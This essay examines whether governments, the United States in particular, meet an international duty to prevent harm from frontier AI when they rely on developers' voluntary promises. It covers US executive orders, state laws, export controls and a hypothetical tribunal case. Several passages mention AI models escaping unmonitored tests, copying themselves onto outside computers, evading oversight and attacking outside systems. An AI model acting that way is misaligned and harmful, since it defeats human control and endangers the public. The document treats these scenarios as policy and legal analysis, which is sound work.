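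The prevention duty leaves room for a state to delegate technical work. The International Law Commission would let a non-public authority evaluate risks for the state, and the climate courts did not require officials to write every technical rule. A government could therefore cite speed and expertise as its reasons for letting an industry body draft the tests.

Speed and expertise explain much less about why nobody outside the industry can enforce the results. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Governments can also move fast once they have a legal power, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

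The argument from expertise can even count against a state that relies on it. If developers hold most of the information that a diligent state has to seek, the state has more reason to require them to share it, because under voluntary disclosure officials will learn only what the companies choose to tell them. Trump may be right that outsiders find the models hard to understand, which would be a reason to hire specialists and give them a legal right of access.

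## What has the United States relied on since 2025?

Until 20 January 2025, the United States government had a limited right to safety information from AI developers. President Joe Biden created this right in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and a later president can revoke it. This order also applied to private companies because Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

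According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, the order required red-teaming and reports to the government for models that posed a serious risk to security and met certain technical conditions. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the figure the European Union later used. The order's definition of risky models included those that could evade human control through deception, and companies had to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. The reporting duty let officials read the results but gave them no power to stop a model.

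### Revocation and the Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, as he later told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). The order he used, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), cancelled many of Biden's policies at once and opens with a general attack on Biden's "radical practices".

Three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which justified the revocation by describing the earlier policies as barriers to innovation. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The replacement also gave them 180 days to write an action plan, but it put no duties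 on developers.

From May 2025, developers no longer had to comply with a second binding rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued it in its last days to restrict exports of advanced chips and of some models' weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department rescinded the rule, but a later summary by the law firm Mayer Brown describes the change as a policy of not enforcing it.

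In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the administration acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood and recommended research on controlling the models. It also called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the plan's cybersecurity measures as voluntary and collaborative throughout. The plan is useful evidence of what the government knew, but it placed no binding obligations on developers.

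### State laws and the attempts to override them

By then Congress had considered stopping the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Act places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's emergency services office.

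Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

Trump responded to state laws in general on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. The text in the Federal Register (2025) names only one of them, a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination. A president cannot repeal a state's law by decree, so Trump told his officials to attack such laws indirectly:

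- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and the states that had them would lose some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while the money lasted.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

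The order also directed officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state rules. The draft had to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but the exceptions do not mention catastrophic risk. SB 53 could be a target, because the order singles out state laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure requirements.

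New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June 2025, which banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not bind anyone until 1 January 2027.

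### Testing by invitation

The federal government became more interested in frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help officials select those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

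The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that this design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, which under Biden's order had included keeping AI systems in line with human values, towards protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks. A model that scores modestly on hacking could still be good at deceiving the people who supervise it, and nothing in the June order would bring that model to the government's attention.

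### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

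The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can try to check its claim.

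On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments. Breaking these promises could therefore have a consequence, unlike breaking the "morally binding" accord of September 2026.

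The directive's legal basis was shaky. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought its authority was plausible, while the Harvard Law Review called the export rules a "strained fit". The main difficulty is that customers use the model over the internet and never receive it, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that the department already had this power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

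### The framework nobody can read

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

The government reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release it. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that national security might justify withholding parts of the document, but wanted to see its standards and procedures. In early November the administration was still refusing to release it, according to *Trump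 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

Members of Congress had meanwhile drafted stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the prior authorization that the International Law Commission recommended for hazardous activities.

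The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on loss of control. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. A tribunal could not count a draft as something the United States had done, but an injured state could use the drafts to show that practical measures were available.

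### Does the United States really rely on promises?

The Congressional Research Service describes federal policy as largely voluntary, and Duball concluded after the September accord that the country would stick to self-regulation. But Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government already runs a licensing system in practice. He set out his reasoning in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and used the same description in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare.

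Conner cites the events of June, when officials forced one company to withdraw its models and, two weeks later, a competitor delayed its launch at their request. No company that had watched this would treat the next request as optional. People with very different politics agree with him. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a contributor wrote that he had been right to predict an involuntary licensing system when Trump signed the June order.

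The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes the opposite view, based on the order's text. It interprets section 3(c) as ruling out compulsory review, although it also describes the secret benchmark as the foundation that such a review would need. A tribunal would probably give Conner's evidence more weight, since it would judge what the government did. The disclaimer covers only powers under that section of the order, and the Commerce Department used a separate statute.

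If Conner is right, a licensing system would help the United States a great deal, because the state would no longer leave the decision to developers. The state would also have shown that it could stop a model worldwide within hours. But the system handles misuse much better than loss of control, as a comparison of the main American measures in December 2026 shows.

| Measure | Can a government enforce it? | Does it address loss of control? | Does it reach models used only inside a company? |
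|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through penalties | Yes, mainly through disclosure | Yes, through risk summaries |
| June testing framework | Not on its own terms | Its stated subject is hacking ability | Only if the developer offers access |
| Export controls | Yes, at once | The government used them against misuse | Only where foreign nationals have access |
| September accord | No | Partly, in a clause on hacking | Yes, if the company keeps its word |

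By 8 July, when news came that OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely, the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face were already back online. Officials had been deciding who could use a finished product, but the danger came from an experiment that was not available to customers.

Secrecy weakens the defence further. The seabed chamber objected to secret contracts because outsiders cannot check them, and the same objection applies to an unpublished framework. The United States could show the framework to judges in confidence, but Conner notes that no outsider knows which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, it could work against the prevention duty, which in environmental cases includes notifying and consulting the states at risk.

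The ICJ also expects a national system, and a handful of interventions probably doesn't amount to one. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as case-by-case interventions "without clear rules". The government acted against Fable because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials about the problem. If Amazon hadn't told them, officials might not have found it.

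Officials may also decide for reasons other than safety. Conner points out that secret rules would let a president approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The dispute does not prove bad faith in June, and the government showed some consistency by restricting OpenAI too. But without published criteria, the United States would struggle to prove that it imposed the restrictions solely on safety grounds.

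On the evidence so far, the federal government relies on companies' promises for most safety measures and on improvised state power to govern the release of models that are good at hacking. It relies mostly on promises to prevent loss of control.

### Why California's law counts

The United States can therefore best answer on loss of control by pointing to a state law, and international law allows it to do so. In its climate opinion, the ICJ repeated the rule that the conduct of "any organ of a State" is an act of that state (collected in a 2026 guide for climate lawyers by Avila, Campos and colleagues). The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility explicitly apply this rule to the organs of a territorial unit, such as a province or an American state.

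Courts usually apply the rule to assign blame. In 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal, and said that Arizona's governor had to comply with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the Court held the United States in breach of its order.

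If Arizona's conduct can put the United States in breach, California's conduct should be able to help it comply. No court has said this about the prevention duty, but the duty requires a country to have effective rules and does not specify which level of government must write them.

SB 53 moves the United States from self-regulation to co-regulation for the developers it applies to, because a developer now violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the act covers much of American frontier AI development. It is less certain how far California could enforce the act against a developer that trained its models in Texas and had few ties to California.

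The act meets the courts' other requirements less well. No California official has to approve a model or a framework, and the emergency services office mostly receives documents. The penalties are also small. In the earlier hypothetical example of two competing developers, a company could gain $4 billion a year by cutting its safety tests, so a $1 million penalty would not change its decision. SB 53 is much better than nothing, but a tribunal that applied stringent due diligence could easily find it too weak.

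### What federal pressure on state laws would mean

The federal government's dispute with the states would have little effect on the country's international responsibility. A country cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so the United States could not defend itself against an injured neighbour's claim by arguing that the Constitution left the matter to California. California's efforts to prevent harm would not be a defence either if federal officials had blocked them.

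The consequences depend on how the override works. If the task force persuaded a court to strike down SB 53 and nothing replaced it, the United States would lose its only law in force that specifically targets catastrophic risk from frontier models. If California instead accepted a federal grant and agreed not to enforce SB 53 for three years, the law would remain on the books without being applied. China also had rules protecting endangered species, and it lost on that issue largely because it did not enforce them.

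A national standard could leave the country better off. Trump's December order calls for a "minimally burdensome" one, and the communications regulator's disclosure standard could in principle require as much as SB 53 while covering developers in all fifty states. The international objection is to a gap in protection, and overriding state laws would not create one if an equally strong federal rule replaced them.

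Even an unsuccessful campaign against state regulation would make it awkward for the United States to cite SB 53 in court as proof of its diligence. The other side would point to the December order, in which the president called excessive state regulation a threat to American leadership. The government could fairly reply that the order never mentions SB 53, provided its lawyers had not since attacked the act.

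### Is repeal worse than never having a rule?

Climate lawyers have argued for years about governments that weaken existing protections. Avila and colleagues say in their guide that failing to "maintain or progressively strengthen" environmental safeguards may be an internationally wrongful act. If the same were true of AI safeguards, the January 2025 revocation could put the United States in breach of international law.

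The second part of the argument, that states must strengthen protection, is much weaker outside climate law. That duty comes mainly from the Paris Agreement, which requires each new national contribution to go beyond the last. No treaty contains a similar requirement for frontier AI. The 1975 treaty in the Pulp Mills case barred Argentina and Uruguay from relaxing their technical requirements, which suggests that states include such a clause when they want one.

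National courts have gone further under their own law. In 2025 Belgium's Constitutional Court held that a two-year delay to stricter limits on polluting vehicles in Brussels reduced existing protection without justification, and it restored the original timetable. France's Council of State annulled a decree that exempted some projects from environmental assessment. Both courts applied a domestic principle against weakening existing protection, which doesn't bind the United States. Avila and colleagues also cite an American appeals court that set aside a weaker rule on power plant emissions, but the Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2022.

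The ICJ's conclusion under customary law was more limited. A state committing a continuing wrongful act must stop, which "may require" it to revoke the laws or measures responsible. But a claimant would first have to prove that the repeal left the state's effort below what due diligence requires, not just that the earlier rule was stricter.

Suppose two countries each have one frontier developer and no reporting requirement. One country never had a requirement, and the other repealed its requirement a year ago. A model then escapes from each developer and causes the same damage abroad. Both governments were making the same effort at the time and are held to the same legal standard, but the country that repealed its requirement would have a harder case to defend. It could not say that it had never thought of the risk, or that it lacked the legal power or practical means to require reports,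 because it had already required them.

The 2023 US executive order mentioned models that evade human control and used an existing statute to make companies report on them. From January 2025 until California's SB 53 took effect almost a year later, the country seems to have had no binding rule aimed specifically at that danger. The government did have agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave federal testers access to major new models, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not cover every frontier developer and provided no public transparency about the tests.

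The government has a reasonable defence. Biden's reporting duty was narrow, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for it but never finished them. NYU Stern's centre considers the 2026 benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than anything in the 2023 order. It is also unclear whether the old duty would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because officials might have received OpenAI's test results every few months without learning that the agents had found a way onto the internet.

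The way the government withdrew the rule is harder to defend. Trump revoked the order three days before he asked for a review of the earlier measures. He asked reviewers to identify which measures obstructed American dominance in AI, but did not ask them to assess what dangers those measures had reduced. By contrast, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic in June 2026 after CAISI's researchers had tested the new safeguards and the company had accepted conditions. The department also kept the power to reimpose the controls. A government that repealed a reporting duty in this way could show a court why it had thought the risk was acceptable.

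## How would a tribunal judge a state that relied on company promises?

Suppose three wealthy countries each host one frontier developer. The developers have published almost identical safety frameworks, and each has promised to monitor its models during internal tests. In March each developer quietly drops the monitoring to release a model on time. In June one of these models escapes from an unmonitored test, gets into the control system of a chemical works in a fourth country, State D, and releases a gas that kills twelve people.

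The three countries differ only in what their governments have done. State A has relied on the developer's public promises. State B has relied on them too, and funds a testing institute that can examine a model if the developer agrees. State C requires developers by law to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its regulator can inspect and penalize developers, but it cannot order them to stop a test or withdraw a model.

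If the prevention duty covers AI at all, it is most likely to cover harms such as deaths from a toxic gas. The table applies the four elements that the judges named in the climate opinions.

| Element | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | None | None that binds developers | Yes, though developers write most of the content |
| Administrative procedures | None | Tests, when the developer agrees | Incident reports and inspections |
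| Enforcement mechanism | None | None | Penalties, but no power to stop a model |
| Vigilance | No rules to apply | Good until a developer refuses | Depends on what the inspectors do |
| Likely result | Fails | Probably fails | Arguable, and better with a record of inspections |

### Three governments and one accident

The tribunal would be judging the government's effort, and the promise was the company's. State A's lawyers would say that the promise was a good one and that nobody would have died if the company had kept it. That may be true, but State A would have done the same if the developer had promised nothing. The company did not have to tell any official that it had stopped monitoring, and an official who found out could only have complained.

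State B has a stronger defence. In January its institute found, in simulated tests, that the model could copy itself onto outside computers. The institute asked to examine the next version, and the developer told it to wait until after the release. By looking for the danger, State B did part of what due diligence requires. But it then knew about the danger and had given itself no means of dealing with it, and State D would probably make the January findings central to its claim.

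A state answers for what it should have known as well as for what it knew, so State B would not have been safer without the institute. State A's ignorance would not excuse it and would be a second failure.

In State C the developer broke the law in March. If inspectors had seen the monitoring at work in February and the developer then hid the change from them, State C would have a strong defence, because it did not have to guarantee against accidents. If nobody had inspected the developer for three years, State C would fail its duty of vigilance, as China did in enforcing its rules on endangered species.

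State C's law also has a gap. The developer could have stopped monitoring without breaking any rule if it had first removed the monitoring from its framework. A tribunal that applied stringent due diligence might therefore expect the state to set some minimum requirements itself and to have the power to halt a dangerous test.

If State B could add only one thing, an enforceable legal duty on developers to follow their frameworks would change the result most. Its institute would still have to wait for the developer's permission even if it had twice as many testers. A right of entry might let it discover that the monitoring had stopped, but the institute would have no rule to cite. An enforceable duty would make the March decision unlawful, supply two of the missing elements and give the institute's existing work a legal use.

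The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than State C's law. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it after its publication in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The code, which lists loss of control among those risks, gives companies one way to show they comply. Meta refused to sign but must still meet the act's requirements by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

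### Could State D sue before the accident?

Suppose a whistleblower tells State D in April that State A's developer has stopped monitoring its tests. Nobody has died yet, but State D wants a court to rule that State A is already in breach. Legal authorities disagree on whether a court could do so.

The obstacle is article 14(3) of the 2001 articles on state responsibility (International Law Commission, 2007), under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice (2007) applied this rule in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. It held that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide happens, so a state that does nothing has not breached the obligation if no genocide follows.

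The Court added that the duty itself begins earlier, as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Otherwise a duty to prevent harm would be pointless. The same is true of environmental harm under the ICJ's 2025 opinion. So State A may have had a duty to act in April without yet being in breach.

For some obligations, the harmful event is part of the breach. The Court also said in 2025 that responsibility does not depend on damage, which seems to conflict with this, but that statement concerns state responsibility in general. Several states raised article 14 in the climate proceedings. According to the text published by the United Nations, the Court declined to decide when a breach begins, saying that this would require assessing the facts of each case.

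The answer probably depends on how a tribunal describes what State A failed to do. The Commission gives the example of a treaty that requires its parties to enact a uniform law. A party that does not enact it is in breach at once, without proof of damage. If customary law contains a separate duty to have a regulatory system, State A was in breach in April and perhaps for years before. If the system is only a means of preventing harm, the breach began in June.

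The climate opinion gives some support to the first reading. The judges listed failing to regulate emissions and failing to assess a project's environmental impact as examples of acts that are wrongful in themselves. But emissions had already done a great deal of harm by then, so the Court did not need to consider a state that had neglected a risk when no harm followed.

State D would have a stronger claim if it complained that State A had never assessed the risk. In 2015 the ICJ decided a dispute over a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua. Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused it significant harm, so it lost that part of the case. The Court still held Costa Rica in breach of customary law because it had not carried out an environmental impact assessment before building the road. The 2025 opinion likewise distinguishes procedural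 duties, such as assessment, from the duty to take protective measures.

A court can also act before it has found any breach. In April 1993, more than two years before Srebrenica, the ICJ ordered Yugoslavia to ensure that armed groups under its influence did not commit genocide. This was a provisional measure, a binding order that protects the parties' rights while a case continues. Yugoslavia ignored it, and in 2007 the Court held that Serbia had breached both the order and the Genocide Convention. State D could ask for an order requiring State A to make its developer restore the monitoring. But State D would need a court with jurisdiction over State A and would have to persuade the judges that the danger was urgent.

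State A's duty would continue after the first death. If copies of the model were still running in June and July, the breach could continue for as long as they did harm. The Commission reads Trail Smelter as a continuing breach of this kind, and notes that a state can make such a breach progressively worse by failing to suppress the pollution.

### What State D would have to prove

State D would not have to show that State A wanted or expected the accident. In the Srebrenica case, the judges rejected the claim that Serbia had been complicit in the genocide because they found no proof that anyone had told the authorities in Belgrade of the decision to kill the men of the town. To establish a failure to prevent the genocide, however, it was enough that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a serious danger.

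The judges inferred that knowledge from several sources. Belgrade knew how much hatred there was around Srebrenica. The European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had pressed President Slobodan Milošević on 14 July to let aid agencies reach the people there. An American general later testified that Milošević claimed to have warned the Bosnian Serb commander not to carry out the massacre. State D would build its case from similar material, such as test results, letters from officials and the developer's published warnings.

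It would then have to show that State A had some means of preventing the harm and did not use them. The Court looked first at Serbia's capacity to influence the killers, which rested on its political, military and financial links with forces in another country. State A would be in a much weaker position to plead that it was powerless. Its developer worked on its own territory, under its own laws, and the government could have proposed a statute at any time. (If parliament had voted the statute down, that would not help, since parliament is part of the state.)

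State A might argue that a law would have made no difference because a company in a hurry would have ignored it. This argument is irrelevant to whether State A breached its duty. The Court held that a state cannot escape responsibility even by proving that all the means it had would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.

The harder question is how serious the failure must be. The Court wrote that a state is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads this as limiting responsibility to manifest breaches. On that reading, State A would probably still lose, because having no rules, procedures or inspectors looks a lot like doing nothing. State B could reply that it had built an institute, hired testers and asked for access, so any failure was not manifest.

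It is unclear whether the same threshold applies outside genocide. The Court said in 2007 that it was not setting a general rule for all duties to prevent, and that the content of such duties varies with their wording and the acts to be prevented. In 2025 it quoted its 2007 judgment when explaining the duty to prevent environmental harm. State B could reasonably argue that the Court adopted the threshold by quoting that judgment. State D would answer that a stringent standard makes little sense if only the most obvious failures count.

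Evidence would also be a problem for State D, though it would have the least trouble proving a case against State A, which has the least law. It can prove that State A had no statute by checking the statute book. To prove that State C's inspectors were careless, it would need their records, which State C holds. A tribunal could draw inferences, as the judges did in Corfu Channel, but State D would still bear the burden of proof.

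### Would State D get any money?

If State D proved a breach, it might win only a declaration. In the Srebrenica case, the Court held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, but refused compensation by thirteen votes to two. Bosnia had not shown with a sufficient degree of certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty, so the Court only declared that Serbia had broken the law.

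State A could therefore avoid paying compensation by using the same argument that could not prevent a finding of breach. If State A shows that its developer would probably have broken a statute and deceived an inspector, State D may get nothing for the twelve deaths.

In Corfu Channel, by contrast, the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain's claim in full, even though Albania had not laid the mines. The International Law Commission concludes from this case that a state that helped cause an injury normally pays for all of it, even if someone else was also to blame, unless part of the damage is clearly due to the other cause. State A could not reduce what it owed by arguing that the developer was careless.

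The two cases can be reconciled because the result in each depends on how confidently a court can say that the missing measure would have worked. A warning from Albania would very likely have kept the destroyers out of the minefield, but nobody could say whether pressure from Belgrade would have stopped the killing.

This gives State D a reason to choose its complaint carefully. Suppose State A's officials learned of the escape on a Monday, and the model reached the chemical works on Thursday. If they said nothing, State D could argue, much as in Corfu Channel, that a warning would have given its engineers three days to disconnect the control system. If State D complained instead that State A never passed a law, it would have to show that parliament would have acted, the company would have obeyed and the monitors would have caught the escape in time. The lack of a statute is easier to prove,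 but the failure to warn is more likely to lead to compensation.

State D could strengthen the longer chain by naming one precise precaution. It might show that developers elsewhere monitored such tests, that the monitors had caught similar escapes within hours, and that the accident took days. The Court gave no percentage for "sufficient" certainty. In 2025 it called the causal test flexible and said the required link may vary with the rule and the injury. It also accepted that a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum when the extent of the damage is uncertain. That would help State D recover the cost of cleaning up after the gas, but it would not help prove what caused the leak.

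Real accidents may involve more parties. Tran points out that companies in several countries often build and deploy a single AI system, and that opaque models already put people who sue over AI harm at a disadvantage. If the escaped model had passed through an unprotected data centre in a fifth country, a tribunal might have to divide responsibility between two governments. State D could also lose compensation for damage it might have avoided after the accident, for example if it left the plant connected for a week after learning of the break-in.

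An order governing State A's future conduct might be worth more to State D than compensation. A state in breach must still perform its duty, must stop any continuing wrongful act, and may have to guarantee that it will not repeat the act. The Court said in 2025 that a competent tribunal could order a party to the Paris Agreement to replace an inadequate climate plan. By analogy, a tribunal might order State A to set up a working system of supervision but let it choose the design.

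### Who else could sue State A?

Each state injured by the accident could bring its own claim, so if the gas had drifted into a neighbour's territory, that neighbour would not have to wait for State D to bring one. The families of the dead could not use the general rules on state responsibility, because those rules operate between states. They would need a human rights treaty or a national law that gave them a claim.

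Countries that suffered no harm might also have a claim. The Court said in 2025 that states owe the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, as it applies to the climate, to the international community as a whole. Any state can therefore complain of a breach. It may ask for the wrongful conduct to stop, for guarantees that it will not be repeated, and for the responsible state to compensate the victims, but not for compensation for itself. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes that scholars see this as the Court's clearest acceptance so far that any state may act on such a duty.

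The same is much less certain for AI. The Court reasoned that every state has an interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A gas leak at one chemical plant does not obviously affect any of these. A bystander state would have a better argument if a model were spreading through computer networks on several continents, but the internet is mostly private equipment on national territory, and no court has treated it as a global commons.

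### Finding a court

An injured state might have a good case but no court with jurisdiction to hear it. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction, or by each making a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction. More than seventy states have made such declarations, many with exceptions.

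The United States is not one of them. It accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, with reservations. Nicaragua later sued it over its support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. After the Court decided in 1984 that it could hear the case, the Reagan administration stopped taking part. In October 1985 it announced that it was withdrawing its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Some American treaties still let the ICJ hear disputes about them, but none of these treaties deals with frontier AI.

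The law of the sea convention has its own compulsory dispute settlement system, which the Philippines used against China without China's cooperation. The United States has never joined the convention. It accepts much of the convention as customary law, but that does not give any tribunal jurisdiction over it. Even against a country that has joined, the convention would help only if the AI system had damaged the sea, for example by opening the valves on an offshore oil platform.

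Other countries with developers are more exposed. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has made a declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction with conditions. Germany has made a declaration too, so it could probably sue Britain over an escaped model. Canada could not, because Britain excludes disputes with Commonwealth members. Britain also requires six months' notice of a claim, which would make it very difficult to get an urgent order over a model that was already spreading. China has made no declaration, but it is a party to the law of the sea convention.

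None of this changes what the law requires. Foster points out that customary law on the climate will still bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement. The same would be true of any customary duty that covered AI. An injured state could protest, negotiate, or take countermeasures, suspending one of its own obligations towards the United States in proportion to the injury. Countermeasures may be of little use to a small country that depends on American trade.

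A judgment does not guarantee payment. In October 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment. Albania did not settle the Corfu Channel award until 1992, when it agreed to pay $2 million.

### Asking the ICJ for an opinion on AI

An advisory opinion would avoid the problem of consent. The United Nations General Assembly can ask the ICJ any legal question, and no country has a veto there. Law students started the campaign for the climate request, and Vanuatu and other small island states took it up. The Court answered about 28 months after the Assembly asked, and all its judges agreed that it had jurisdiction and should reply.

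The United States could object that a question about frontier AI was really a lawsuit against it, since many of the developers are American. Britain made a similar objection when the UN General Assembly asked about Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, but the International Court of Justice answered the question in 2019. A question about states in general would be easier to defend than one that mentioned an American company or a particular incident.

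The wording of the Assembly's request would matter a great deal. If the Assembly asked only whether states must prevent serious harm from AI, the Court could answer that they must exercise due diligence to do so, and governments could still disagree about everything else. It would be more useful for the Assembly to ask the questions that would decide State A's case: whether the duty covers harm that is not environmental, whether a state can meet it without binding rules for developers, and whether failing to make such rules is a breach before any accident.

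Asking the judges also carries a risk for the states most worried about AI. The judges might say that customary international law does not yet require states to prevent purely digital harm, which would leave a government that now has an arguable claim with a much worse one. The judges would also have much weaker scientific evidence than in the climate case.

The ICJ's answer would not bind anyone or compensate a victim, but it could still affect decisions in other courts and in ministries. Foster expects lawyers to use the climate opinion in litigation around the world, and government advisers to take it seriously. If the ICJ said that a state must make some safety requirements binding on AI developers, a government in State A's position would struggle to claim afterwards that it had thought promises were enough.
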